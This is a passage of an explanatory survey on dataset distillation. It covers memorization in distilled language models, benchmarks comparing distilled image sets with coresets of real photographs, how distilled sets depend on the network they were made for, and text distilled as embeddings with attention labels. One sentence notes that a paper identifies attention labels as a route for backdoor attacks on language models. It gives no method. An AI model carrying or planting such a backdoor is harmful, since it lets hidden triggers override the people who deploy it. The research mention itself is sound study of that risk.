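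Evidence from ordinary text is more reassuring. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million text passages. They trained a student with 1.4 billion weights on the same passages using the teacher's soft labels, and fine-tuned a third model of the student's size in the usual way. They counted a passage as memorized if a model given its first 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly.

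The teacher had memorized 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The student memorized only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the ordinary model had not. Students trained only on text written by the teacher memorized 2.7 times as many of these passages as students trained on soft labels (the teacher's probabilities).

The two studies measured different things, which may be why temperature had opposite effects. Borkar and colleagues gave the student every passage and tested whether it could recite them, while Behrens and Zdeborová tested whether it could recover classes it had never seen. A higher temperature reduced memorization in the language models, possibly because more even labels put less weight on the exact next word. In the experiments with hidden examples, it generally increased leakage because it made the teacher's smaller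 values easier for the student to learn from.

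## How well distilled sets train models compared with real images

Models trained on recent distilled sets come closest to the accuracy of models trained on the full data when a teacher model supplies soft labels. With 50 images per class and a ResNet-18 student, Ma and colleagues reached 70.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.6% for the full data, and 61.3% on ImageNet-1K, compared with 69.8%.

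In papers that propose distillation methods, the main comparison includes only other distillation methods. Several re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026 also trained the same student models on equal numbers of photographs, with the same kinds of labels.

### Distilled sets and chosen photographs

Mittal and colleagues compared six diffusion-based methods and FADRM+ with four ways of choosing photographs. FADRM+ builds on SRe2L and optimizes images directly. Of the four ways of choosing photographs, one was random, one used clustering, and two scored each photograph by difficulty.

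The better of the two difficulty scores, the area under the margin (AUM), comes from training a classifier on the full data for T epochs. In each epoch, the margin is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class:

> AUM = (1/T) · Σₜ (score for the correct class − highest other score, at epoch t)

A photograph's margin is its score for its labeled class minus its highest score for any other class, so scores of 5 and 3 give a margin of 2. A photograph with a low average margin is hard to classify, or perhaps mislabeled. Mittal and colleagues discarded the hardest photographs in each class and sampled evenly across the remaining levels of difficulty.

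They then trained students on each set with hard labels, soft labels from one teacher, or hard labels combined with soft labels from four teachers. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K with 10 and 50 images per class. The same network reaches 69.8% when trained on the full dataset.

| Training set | Hard, 10 | Hard, 50 | One teacher, 10 | One teacher, 50 | Four teachers, 10 | Four teachers, 50 |
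|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best distilled set | 15.6% | 39.3% | 46.0% | 60.4% | 51.2% | 59.8% |
| FADRM+ | 9.6% | 18.6% | 46.0% | 58.5% | 48.9% | 56.6% |
| Random photographs | 9.3% | 39.2% | 44.6% | 60.6% | 50.8% | 60.5% |
| Best coreset | 18.9% | 43.5% | 46.9% | 61.0% | 51.4% | 60.7% |

With hard labels, the best of the seven distilled sets clearly beat random photographs at 10 images per class but only tied with them at 50. The best coreset beat both at each size. Results were similar for a ResNet-50 at 50 images per class, with 44.8% for the best distilled set and 48.9% for the best coreset, compared with 76.1% for the full data.

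The coresets had one advantage because Mittal and colleagues tried five cutoffs for discarding hard photographs and kept the one that gave the best hard-label accuracy. The choice of cutoff affected the comparison at 10 images per class, where AUM scored 18.4% after discarding the hardest 90% of photographs, 15.1% after discarding the hardest half and 10.1% after discarding the hardest tenth. With a less suitable cutoff, the best distilled set would have won. At 50 images per class, AUM beat every distilled set at all five cutoffs.

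Soft labels hid most of these differences. With one teacher and 50 images per class, all eleven sets scored between 58.5% and 61.0%. FADRM+ scored 58.5%, only 2.5 points below the best coreset, although with hard labels its images had trained a student to less than half the accuracy of random photographs. Reporting only the soft-label score would give a misleading impression of those images.

The coresets may lead partly because they cover the data better. For each class, Mittal and colleagues found the validation image least like anything in the small training set and measured its similarity to the nearest training image. This similarity averaged 0.66 for AUM, 0.65 for ManifoldGD (the best diffusion-based method at this size) and 0.62 for the FADRM images. The gap between AUM and ManifoldGD is too small to explain much of AUM's lead. AUM's photographs also differed more from one another.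 The difference is visible in the bald eagles, which vary in pose, background and lighting in AUM's set, while two of the diffusion-based methods repeat nearly the same eagle several times.

### The same amount of training on the full data

A student trained on a small set usually takes far fewer steps than one trained on the full data. For example, 300 passes over 10,000 images equal about 2.3 passes over ImageNet-1K. Dey and colleagues therefore compared each small set with the full data using the same amount of computation for both. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 with hard labels.

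| Training set | 10 images per class | 50 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned diffusion model (Minimax) | 6.3% | 19.6% | 25.5% |
| Stitched crops (RDED) | 14.3% | 38.5% | 44.4% |
| Stitched crops of suitable difficulty (CA2D) | 15.3% | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Random photographs | 5.1% | 28.5% | 40.9% |
| Coreset of suitable difficulty (CAD-Prune) | 12.6% | 40.2% | 47.4% |
| Full data, equal computation | 41.9% | 62.5% | 65.9% |

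Someone who already has the full data would do much better to spend the same computation on it.

Dey and colleagues developed both CAD-Prune and CA2D. CAD-Prune trains a network on the full data with the same amount of computation that the student will get, and finds the photographs the network is still learning near the end of training. CA2D cuts patches from such photographs and stitches them together. With hard labels on ImageNet-1K, CA2D beat the coreset at 10 and 50 images per class. But both of the successful distillation methods in the table make collages of photographs. The four others that Dey and colleagues tested on ImageNet-1K, which optimize or generate images, all did worse than random photographs at 50 images per class.

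Accuracies from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Models trained on images from the Minimax method reached 14.5% accuracy at 10 images per class in Mittal and colleagues' test and 6.3% here, presumably because the training settings differed. But in both tests, at 50 images per class, they were less accurate than models trained on randomly chosen photographs.

Dey and colleagues also repeated the test with a new soft label for every altered version of an image, as SRe2L does. At 100 images per class, the best distilled set reached 62.1%, random photographs 62.9% and the best coreset 63.3%, compared with 65.9% for the full data. Beyond about ten images per class, accuracy depended mainly on the amount of training and hardly at all on which or how many photographs the set contained. Dey and colleagues recommend no longer using this test to judge distillation methods, since almost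 any set of real images does well on it.

### Small datasets and very small sets

*DD-Ranking* (2025), a benchmark with a public leaderboard, scores each method on two differences:

> hard label recovery = full-data accuracy − distilled-set accuracy, both with hard labels
>
> improvement over random = distilled-set accuracy − accuracy with random photographs, both with the method's own kind of labels and training settings

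Hard label recovery measures how far a distilled set's accuracy falls below that of the full data, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, trajectory matching scored 23.7 points below the full data but 30.9 points above random photographs. On ImageNet-1K, also with ten images per class, SRe2L scored 55.0 points below the full data and 15.6 points below random photographs. None of the seven methods tested on ImageNet-1K beat random photographs at 10 or 50 images per class. At one image per class, only RDED did, by 1.6 points.

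The benchmark also shows that accuracy can depend heavily on altering the images during training, for example by cropping them. Without such changes, the accuracy of a method called EDC on ImageNet-1K fell from 48.6% to 12.5% at ten images per class.

*DD-Ranking* ranks Guo and colleagues' difficulty-aligned trajectory matching highly on small datasets. The benchmark and the method come from the same laboratory in Singapore, but Dey and colleagues independently found that matching methods do well at this scale. On TinyImageNet with hard labels and ten images per class, ordinary trajectory matching reached 20.1% accuracy, compared with 11.4% for the best coreset and 6.9% for random photographs. This kind of small network reaches about 38% when trained on the full data. When a teacher model supplied one soft label per image, trajectory matching and random photographs both reached 26.1%.

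Trajectory matching has not carried this advantage over to larger networks. Dey and colleagues computed its loss for a range of training sets, using a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet. The loss was about 0.999 for all of them, although some sets trained much better students than others. A loss near 1 means the student has hardly moved closer to the teacher's later weights, so the optimizer gets almost no guidance on how to improve the images. In a test run, 10,000 rounds of distillation barely changed the loss or the accuracy.

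Mittal and colleagues also found cases where distilled sets beat coresets of real images. For ImageNette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, they trained a ten-layer network with hard labels. With ten images per class, the best distilled set gave 63.2% accuracy and the best coreset 60.7%. With 50 per class, the coreset did better, with 81.0% against 77.8%. Liu and colleagues report 94.6% for the same architecture trained on the full dataset. Distilled sets also beat coresets on ImageNette at ten images per class with four teachers, but not with one.

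On ImageNet-1K with five images per class and one teacher, FADRM+ reached 34.2% accuracy and AUM 32.1%, far below the 69.8% for the full dataset. These results may understate what distillation can do with five images per class, because Mittal and colleagues drew the five at random from sets of 50, and images optimized as a group can lose much of their value when separated.

### "Lossless" distillation

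A few papers report distilled sets that train models as well as the full data does. These sets are a much larger share of the original dataset than the usual 10 or 50 images per class. The first three rows of the table come from Guo and colleagues in 2023, who used a small convolutional network. The last two come from Liu and colleagues in 2026, who used a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Share of original size | Reduced set | Random photographs | Full data |
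|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 85.5% | 78.4% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 57.5% | 42.8% | 56.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 10% | 39.7% | 15.0% | 37.6% |
| ImageNette | 54% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | 53% | 69.0% | – | 69.0% |

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their sets are lossless only for the network used to make them. *DD-Ranking* tested the method on TinyImageNet with the same 50 images per class but with hard labels instead of learned soft ones, and accuracy was 13.5 points lower than with the full data. When Dey and colleagues replaced the learned labels with a teacher's, the distilled images reached 37.4% accuracy, compared with 36.9% for random photographs labeled the same way. By that measure, a random tenth of TinyImageNet is also nearly lossless if a teacher trained on the whole dataset labels it.

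The ImageNet-1K result comes from a mixed set of 700 images per class. Liu and colleagues generate only 50 of these and fill the rest with real photographs that a model trained on the synthetic images gets wrong, so the set is closer to a coreset than to a distilled set. On ImageNette, a model trained on a random half of the data scored less than a point below one trained with their method.

The teacher may also limit how well any student can do in this test. Liu and colleagues used soft labels from a ResNet-18 and reported 70.1% for a ResNet-101, a much larger network, on both the reduced set and the full data. A ResNet-50 trained on the full data in the usual way reaches 76.1%. A ResNet-101 trained only to match a ResNet-18 may gain little from the missing half of the images.

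The percentages in the table count only images and leave out the stored soft labels.

### The cost of making a distilled set

Mittal and colleagues timed several methods on ImageNet-1K using a single A100 GPU.

| Method | Hours for 10 images per class | Hours for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| ManifoldGD (steered diffusion) | 12.8 | 51.7 |
| MGD³ (steered diffusion) | 11.8 | 50.7 |
| Unmodified diffusion model | 1.4 | 7.0 |
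| FADRM+ | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Clustering | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Concept-based coreset | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| AUM | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A coreset method scores the photographs once, however many it selects, while a distillation method has to make every image, so coreset methods take less time at 50 images per class. At 10 images per class, the unmodified diffusion model and FADRM+ both take less time than AUM. These times exclude training any ready-made generator or teacher, which favors the diffusion-based methods most.

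The computation needed for distillation doesn't always grow in proportion to the size of the distilled set. Guo and colleagues found that distilling 1,000 images per class on CIFAR-10 took only about 5% more computation than distilling 50, because the images in larger sets change less and the optimization finishes sooner.

### Responses from distillation researchers

Some researchers who develop distillation methods accept part of the criticism. Shang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on RDED, blame the poor results of SRe2L and its successors on lost information and argue that synthetic images should stay close to the real data. Their method reaches 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet-1K with ten images per class and a teacher's labels, compared with 69.8% for the full data. Mittal and colleagues got 46.9% from a coreset of real images with one teacher, so any advantage of synthetic images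 over well-chosen real ones is probably small.

Liu and colleagues also argue that synthetic images are useful to people who can't choose a coreset because they have no access to the original data. A version of their method that doesn't use the original images reached 58.2% on ImageNet-1K with 50 images per class and a teacher's labels. But it relies on a diffusion model and a teacher already trained on ImageNet-1K. For a private collection of medical scans, someone with access would first have to train both models on the scans.

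## Why distilled sets depend on the network they were made for

The optimizer improves a synthetic image by measuring how the image affects a particular network. The finished images can therefore fit that network's architecture and starting weights in addition to the data, so a distilled set that trains one network well may be of little use for training another.

### Known and unknown starting weights

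The table compares the accuracy Wang and colleagues got from 100 distilled images with known and with random starting weights. The last two columns show accuracy for 100 random photographs and for one averaged photograph per class, both tested on random starting weights.

| Dataset | Known weights | Random weights | Random photographs | Averaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.6% | 79.5% | 68.6% | 77.1% |
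| CIFAR-10 | 54.0% | 36.8% | 21.3% | 22.3% |

Not knowing the starting weights lowered accuracy by about 17 points on both datasets. On MNIST, this removed nearly all the advantage over averaging the real digits. The MNIST result had a standard deviation of 8.1 points across 200 test networks, so the same images worked much better from some starting weights than from others.

Images distilled for a known set of starting weights look noisy because they encode those weights. When the images are optimized for many sets of starting weights, pixel changes that help with only one set tend to cancel out, leaving mostly information about the classes.

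A distilled set can also be made for networks whose starting weights are unknown but similar. Wang and colleagues distilled 100 images to adapt networks from one collection of digits to another. For networks trained on USPS, a set of handwritten digits from mail, the images gave 93.2% accuracy on MNIST when the weights were known and 92.7% for unseen networks that had learned USPS from different random starts. For networks trained on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 96.2% with known weights to 85.2% for unseen networks, and random real digits did almost as well at 84.6%. Training on the same data therefore doesn't always make networks similar enough to share a distilled set. Shared starting weights also matter in subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait.

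### How many points a linear model needs

Linear regression shows why a few distilled examples can't work for all starting weights. Suppose a model with two weights (a, b) predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, and its loss is ½(prediction − label)². In the real data, each label equals 3x₁ − x₂, so the correct weights are (3, −1). The gradient for a training point is the prediction error multiplied by the input vector (x₁, x₂).

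Take a distilled set that contains only the point (3, −1) with label 1, and a learning rate of 1.

| Starting weights | Prediction | Error | Gradient | Weights after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | (−3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | (3, −1) | (−2, 2) |

From (0, 0), the model reaches the target in one step, although the label is false (the true rule gives 10). From (1, 1), it ends up farther away than it started. Changing the label or the learning rate wouldn't get it to the target, because a single point can only move the weights along one line, and the line through (1, 1) in the direction (3, −1) misses the target.

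The two points (1, 0), labeled 3, and (0, 1), labeled −1, are enough. The gradient of the mean loss is ½(a − 3, b + 1), so a step with a learning rate of 2 subtracts (a − 3, b + 1) from the weights (a, b) and leaves (3, −1), whatever their starting values.

For the general case, put M synthetic points with D inputs each into the rows of a matrix X, and their labels into y. One step on the mean loss gives:

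> θ₁ = θ₀ − (η/M) · Xᵀ(Xθ₀ − y) = (I − (η/M) · XᵀX) · θ₀ + (η/M) · Xᵀy

For every θ₀ to lead to the same result, the bracket in front of θ₀ must be zero, which means XᵀX = (M/η) · I. The matrix I has rank D, and XᵀX has rank at most M, because each point adds at most one. The set therefore needs at least as many points as the data have input dimensions (M ≥ D). Wang and colleagues derive this bound assuming that the inputs in the real data are linearly independent, so that only one set of weights is best.

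When M equals D, the same condition forces every label to follow the true rule, which is why the one-weight example in the first section needed x ≈ 3.16 and y ≈ 9.49. An example whose label breaks that rule can work when the starting weights are known, but not in a set of minimum size that must work from every start.

An MNIST image has 784 inputs and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so 100 images fall far short of the bound. Taking more steps doesn't remove this limit in a linear model, because training never changes the part of the starting weights at right angles to all the distilled points. Distilled sets can still work for randomly initialized networks because standard initialization draws weights from a fixed distribution rather than arbitrary ones. Wang and colleagues suggest distilling for distributions in which the loss behaves similarly around each set of starting weights.

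### Transfer to other architectures

Most later methods draw new starting weights throughout distillation, but many still use only one architecture. This is usually a three-layer ConvNet, because distilling with a larger network takes too much computation. *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* tested how well sets distilled with one architecture train others. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class.

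| Method | Usual ConvNet | ConvNet without normalization | ResNet | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching with random image changes | 53.2% | 36.4% | 34.1% | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Distribution matching | 49.2% | 35.2% | 35.5% | 41.2% | 34.9% |
| Trajectory matching | 64.4% | 41.6% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 34.2% |
| KIP with a convolutional kernel | 62.7% | 58.2% | 45.8% | 30.1% | 57.2% |
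| Neural feature regression | 65.5% | 65.5% | 57.7% | 59.4% | 61.9% |

VGG, like AlexNet, is an older image classifier. The ResNet and VGG here use batch normalization. The first two columns are the same for neural feature regression because its usual test network has no normalization layers.

With AlexNet, trajectory matching lost its lead over gradient matching and distribution matching. Testing a distilled set on a different network can therefore badly understate how well it trains the network it was made for.

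Large networks often do worse than small ones when trained on few examples, so distillation does not cause all of the loss. Zhong and Liu (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Architecture Overfitting on Distilled Datasets*, measured this effect separately. With ten random photographs per class from CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 scored 4.9 points below the three-layer network. The gap was 18.6 points with images from neural feature regression and 35.5 points with images from trajectory matching (28.1% against 63.6%). Accuracy with so few photographs is low and has less room to fall, but the difference between the gaps is too large for that to be the main explanation.

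Transfer improves as the distilled set grows. *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023) gives these results for trajectory matching on CIFAR-10:

| Training set | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 image per class | 41.1% | 34.0% | 24.2% |
| 10 per class | 63.2% | 48.8% | 52.1% |
| 50 per class | 71.6% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| 100 per class | 72.4% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| Full data | 89.6% | 88.9% | 94.8% |

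Trained on distilled sets, VGG-16 trails the ConvNet by 17 points at one image per class and by less than 2 at 100, but with the full data it leads by 5. A researcher who used any of these distilled sets to choose an architecture, one of the field's original aims, would pick the wrong one. The network can also change how methods rank. At ten images per class, distribution matching scored higher than gradient matching with the ConvNet (53.1% to 50.3%) but lower with ResNet-18 (38.5% to 40.3%).

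Newer kinds of distilled data have the same problem. *Multimodal Dataset Distillation via Phased Teacher Models* (2026) tested LoRS, an earlier method that distills pairs of images and captions. The method's score, the average share of searches that returned the correct match in the top 1, 5 or 10 results, was 34.3% with the image and text networks used for distillation, 26.7% with a different text network and 17.0% with a different image network.

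### Proposed causes

One explanation is that unconstrained pixels allow fine noise in the distilled images. Cazenavette and colleagues argued in 2023 that this noise fits the architecture used for distillation. *DIVER* also points to the mismatch between the simple networks used for distillation and the more complex networks people usually want to train.

Normalization layers are another likely cause. In the comparison of five methods, removing them from the ConvNet while keeping the rest of the design the same lowered trajectory matching's score by 22.8 points. The three methods that transferred worst to the network without normalization had all used instance normalization during distillation, which rescales each image's features separately.

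*Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* distilled CIFAR-100 to one image per class using twelve versions of the ConvNet, which combined two widths with six normalization settings. Images made with a narrow network and layer normalization trained the same network to 25.3% accuracy, but only to 13.4% when the normalization was removed. Images made with a wide network and batch normalization trained all twelve versions to between 22.7% and 28.8%. Choosing the distillation network carefully can therefore avoid much of this dependence, at least among similar networks.

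The images also look different depending on the network. Those made with AlexNet resembled those made with the ConvNet, which may be why the ConvNet's images worked so well for AlexNet under this method. Images made with ResNet and VGG looked much less natural.

A distilled set can depend on the training procedure as well as on the network. When the same study optimized images by backpropagating through a short training run of fixed length, the images became steadily worse for students trained in the ordinary way, because the optimizer had tuned them for a student that stops after that number of steps.

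### Pools, generators and several teachers

One way to keep images from fitting a single network too closely is to use many networks. Neural feature regression keeps a pool of ten that have reached different stages of training. In each round, the method picks one at random, uses it to improve the images, and then trains it a little on the current distilled set. Once a network has had 100 such updates, a new random one replaces it. All ten have the same architecture, but the resulting images transferred better to ResNet, VGG and AlexNet than those of the other four methods. The pool may not be the only reason, because the method also used a wider network and batch normalization.

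The study suggests adding other architectures to the pool, but warns that their gradients can differ enough to make the optimization unstable. Zhou, Zhong and Chen (2024), in *Improve Cross-Architecture Generalization on Dataset Distillation*, nevertheless drew from a pool of different models according to set probabilities. They also used knowledge distillation when training the student, and report better results than existing methods across a range of test models.

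*DiM* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) combines a pool of architectures with an image generator, which it trains so that networks from the pool give similar scores to generated and real images. At a budget equivalent to ten images per class on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 finally outperformed the smaller ConvNet, with 69.2% accuracy against 66.2%.

The pool contributed little to this result. With a budget of 50 images per class, accuracy averaged over three test networks was 73.1% when the pool held only ConvNets and 73.9% when it held three architectures. Even without a matching step, images from a plain generator trained a ResNet-18 slightly better than a ConvNet (69.1% against 68.1%). The comparison with fixed distilled sets is also uneven, because the generator produces new images throughout the student's training, so the student sees far more than ten or 50 different images per class.

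Generators also help fixed sets. Cazenavette and colleagues (2023) optimized a generator's inputs instead of pixels, then trained four architectures that had played no part in the distillation, including a vision transformer, on the resulting images. With one image per class, the generator raised trajectory matching's average accuracy across those architectures and ten ImageNet subsets from 25.4% to 29.0%. On CIFAR-10, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 23.4% to 30.2% but the vision transformer's only from 21.2% to 22.7%. Transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, so they differ more from a ConvNet than a ResNet does.

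*DIVER* instead repairs a finished distilled set with a pretrained diffusion model. The repair takes about 2.5 seconds per image on one consumer GPU and doesn't need the original data, so someone who receives a distilled set could do it themselves.

Several methods that optimize images against a trained teacher now use more than one teacher. *FADRM* (2025) describes one version with a single ResNet-18 teacher and another, FADRM+, with an ensemble, and reports that FADRM+ beat earlier methods on ImageNet-1K for students of various sizes. But using several teachers doesn't guarantee good images, as the poor results of FADRM+ with hard labels showed.

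### Changing how the student trains

Zhong and Liu left the distilled images alone and changed the student's training. Their first technique, DropPath, randomly skips parts of a deep network during training, which makes it behave more like the shallow network that produced the images. If x is the output of one block of layers, DropPath replaces it with

> (m / p) · x, where m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

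Dividing by p keeps the average output the same. Training starts with p = 1 so that the whole network can learn something first. Then p falls in stages to 0.5 and rises to 0.8 at the end.

Their second technique is knowledge distillation from a small teacher. They train the three-layer network on the distilled set, then train the large network to match both the small network's outputs and the labels. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, distilled by trajectory matching.

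| Student's training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.9% | 28.1% |
| Better optimizer settings and more varied image changes | 51.3% | 39.8% |
| The same, with DropPath | 60.7% | 47.5% |
| The same, with a small teacher | 61.4% | 49.9% |
| The same, with both | 67.4% | 63.8% |

With both techniques, the ResNet-50 slightly outperformed the ordinary three-layer network, which scored 63.6%. The techniques also let it beat the small network when both networks trained on just 100 photographs, so part of the original problem was that large networks are hard to train on so few examples. But the distilled images were still just as specific to the architecture they were made for. The ResNet-50 received much of their information through a teacher with that architecture.

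*Boosting the Cross-Architecture Generalization of Dataset Distillation through an Empirical Study* (2023) also uses the distillation network as a guide, but trains it on the original data. The student then learns from that network's features, which provide information from the full dataset that the distilled images may lack.

The soft labels in most current methods have a similar effect. *Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors* (2025) reports these results for TinyImageNet with 50 images per class and a teacher's labels:

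| Training set | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 44.0% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| Diffusion-based set | 50.3% | 53.6% | 54.7% |
| Full data | 61.9% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

Here larger students do better, the reverse of the older pattern. The diffusion-based images came from the matching 200 classes of a distilled ImageNet-1K and weren't made for TinyImageNet. The teacher's labels probably account for much of this result, as they did with random photographs.

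Fixed sets made without a teacher's labels have also improved. *Hyperbolic Dataset Distillation* (2025), which modifies distribution matching, reports 61.3% on CIFAR-10 for the ConvNet with ten images per class. AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 scored between 56.8% and 58.6%. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues also tested their ImageNet-1K images with DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, as a student and reported that the images worked well for it too.

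### Distilled sets for pretrained models

Many people now build image classifiers by training only a linear classifier on the features of a large pretrained model, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) distilled images to train such linear classifiers.

Their method is a simpler form of gradient matching. Each round draws a random linear classifier W, passes real and synthetic images through the pretrained model and W, and computes the classification losses ℓ_real and ℓ_syn. The optimizer then changes the synthetic images to reduce

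> 1 − cos(∂ℓ_real/∂W, ∂ℓ_syn/∂W)

Only the gradient for W has to match, which is much easier than matching the gradients of a whole network.

The experiment used four pretrained models on ImageNet-1K, with one image per class. Each column of the table is a model that was given a new linear classifier, and each of the first four rows is a model that the distilled images came from.

| Training set | CLIP | DINO-v2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
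|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled with CLIP | 63.0% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 39.5% |
| Distilled with DINO-v2 | 54.1% | 75.0% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| Distilled with EVA-02 | 55.5% | 65.9% | 70.3% | 51.8% |
| Distilled with MoCo-v3 | 41.4% | 66.9% | 57.2% | 63.2% |
| Random photographs | 31.7% | 50.3% | 37.7% | 38.8% |
| Most typical photographs | 53.9% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 57.4% |
| Full data | 78.7% | 83.0% | 81.7% | 76.5% |

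With one distilled image per class, DINO-v2 came within 8 points of its accuracy with the full data. Much of that accuracy came from pretraining, since one random photograph per class already gave 50.3%. Each model did clearly better with its own distilled images than with the most typical photographs, those whose features lie closest to the class average.

The advantage often disappeared when the images were used with another model. The distilled images beat the typical photographs in only five of the twelve such cases in the table. Images distilled using CLIP were barely better than random photographs when used with MoCo-v3. However, this comparison favored the typical photographs, because they were selected using the model being tested.

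Transfer depended heavily on how the method stored the images. It optimizes a pyramid of versions of each image, at sizes from 1 × 1 to 256 × 256, rather than separate pixels, then enlarges them all to full size and adds them up. It begins with the coarsest version and adds finer ones later. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, replacing the pyramid with ordinary pixels lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 85.7% on the model used to make the images, and from 77.8% to 67.1% on other models. The much larger drop on other models is good evidence that separately optimized pixels pick up network-specific patterns.

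Random crops, flips and noise during distillation mattered even more. Without them, accuracy dropped to 68.6% on the same model and 33.3% on others.

Distilled images also transferred better between models that represent images in similar ways. To measure this similarity, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann found each image's nearest neighbors in both models and counted how many neighbors were the same. DINO-v2 and EVA-02 had the highest overlap, 0.39, and CLIP and MoCo-v3 had the lowest, 0.18. Ranking the pairs by transfer gave a similar order, although four models make only six pairs.

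A follow-up, *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching* (2026), describes the computational demands of the 2025 method as prohibitive. It reports better accuracy with less computation, again using one image per class and a linear classifier.

Dependence on the network can also be useful, because the distilled images may show what a model relies on. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann distilled Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds in which each breed appears against its own kind of background. The test set switches the backgrounds. With the full training data, a classifier built on DINO-v2 classified 78.1% of the test images correctly, while one built on MoCo-v3 managed 35.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The images distilled with DINO-v2 showed mostly recognizable dogs, while in those distilled with MoCo-v3 only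 the backgrounds were clear.

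## Distilled text as embeddings and as readable sentences

Distilled text is often less portable than distilled images, because the easiest way to distill text produces vectors that only certain models can use as input. Any image classifier can process the pixels of a distilled image, even if it learns little from them.

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An optimizer can raise a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, but there is no token one percent of the way from "good" to "bad", so the choice of tokens has no gradient. Trying every sequence is infeasible, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

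A language model first uses an embedding table to convert each token into a vector of real numbers. The later layers work only with these vectors, and gradients can reach them. Some researchers therefore optimize the embeddings and leave them as vectors, while others try to obtain real tokens.

### Optimizing embeddings

Sucholutsky and Schonlau distilled text as embeddings in 2019. They cut or padded every real text to a fixed length and looked up each word in GloVe, a published table of word embeddings. This turned each text into a grid of numbers, which they treated like an image with one color channel. The distilled "sentences" are grids of the same kind. They start as random numbers, and the optimizer adjusts every value, along with the soft labels and the learning rate.

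For IMDB, a collection of positive and negative movie reviews, the distilled set consisted of two "reviews" of 400 vectors each. A convolutional network with random starting weights reached 69.6% accuracy after training on them, compared with 87.1% when trained on the full data. Random real reviews did no better than guessing in a similar test, but that test allowed only ten gradient steps, far fewer than usual.

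As with images, distilled text worked better when the network's starting weights were known. On a task with six types of question, a recurrent network trained on six distilled sentences reached 98% of its full-data accuracy when it started from known weights, but only 69% when it started from random ones.

Li and Li (2021), in *Data Distillation for Text Classification*, applied the idea to eight larger datasets. Their distilled sets had 0.1% as many examples as the original data, or 0.01% for two sets of Amazon reviews. Models trained on them reached, on average, 92% of the accuracy obtained with the full data. On AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, training on 30 distilled examples per topic gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for the same number of random articles and 88.2% for the full data. Li and Li chose to produce what they call "human-unreadable numeric matrixes"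 because the data were meant for training networks, not for people to read.

Maekawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Distillation with Attention Labels for Fine-tuning BERT*, moved to BERT, a pretrained transformer. Transformers use attention, in which each token gives weights to all the tokens in the text, and the weights determine how much information it takes from each. BERT computes 144 such sets of weights for every token, one for each of 12 heads in each of 12 layers. The 2023 method adds attention labels to the distilled set, which specify what these weights should be for the marker that opens the text. BERT's classifier reads its answer from that marker. The student then minimizes

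> task loss + λ · average over layers and heads of KL(ã ‖ a)

where ã is the attention label, a is the student's own attention, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The optimizer adjusts the attention labels together with the embeddings.

The table shows BERT's accuracy after a single gradient step on one distilled example per class. SST-2 consists of positive and negative phrases from movie reviews, and QNLI consists of pairs of questions and sentences, labeled by whether the sentence answers the question.

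| Labels | AG News | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 87.4% | 81.6% | 68.6% |
| Soft | 88.4% | 82.5% | 76.4% |
| Hard, with attention labels | 93.2% | 90.1% | 85.9% |
| Full data | 94.6% | 92.7% | 91.8% |

Every run started from the same pretrained BERT, and only a small output layer had random weights, so this was close to the easy case of known starting weights. The examples were also suited to a particular number of training steps. With soft labels and attention labels, training on the same two SST-2 examples for five steps instead of one lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 85.8%.

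Attention labels are another part of a distilled set that nobody can check by reading, and *Attention Hijacking* identifies them as a vulnerability to backdoor attacks.

### Turning the vectors back into words

To see what their vectors contained, Sucholutsky and Schonlau replaced each one with the word with the closest embedding. One of the two IMDB reviews became a list that starts "editor panoramic brewing swat regency medley arts fleet". The other starts "que yeah dump misled speculate bait substandard uncovered".

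Neither list makes sense as a sentence, but a person can guess which one is positive. The first later includes "poignant" and "unforgettable", while the second repeats "stupid", "shoddy" and "dump". In the set for question types, one list starts "whom engineer grandfather joan officer" and another starts "suburb ports adjacent mountains nearest", which suggest questions about people and places.

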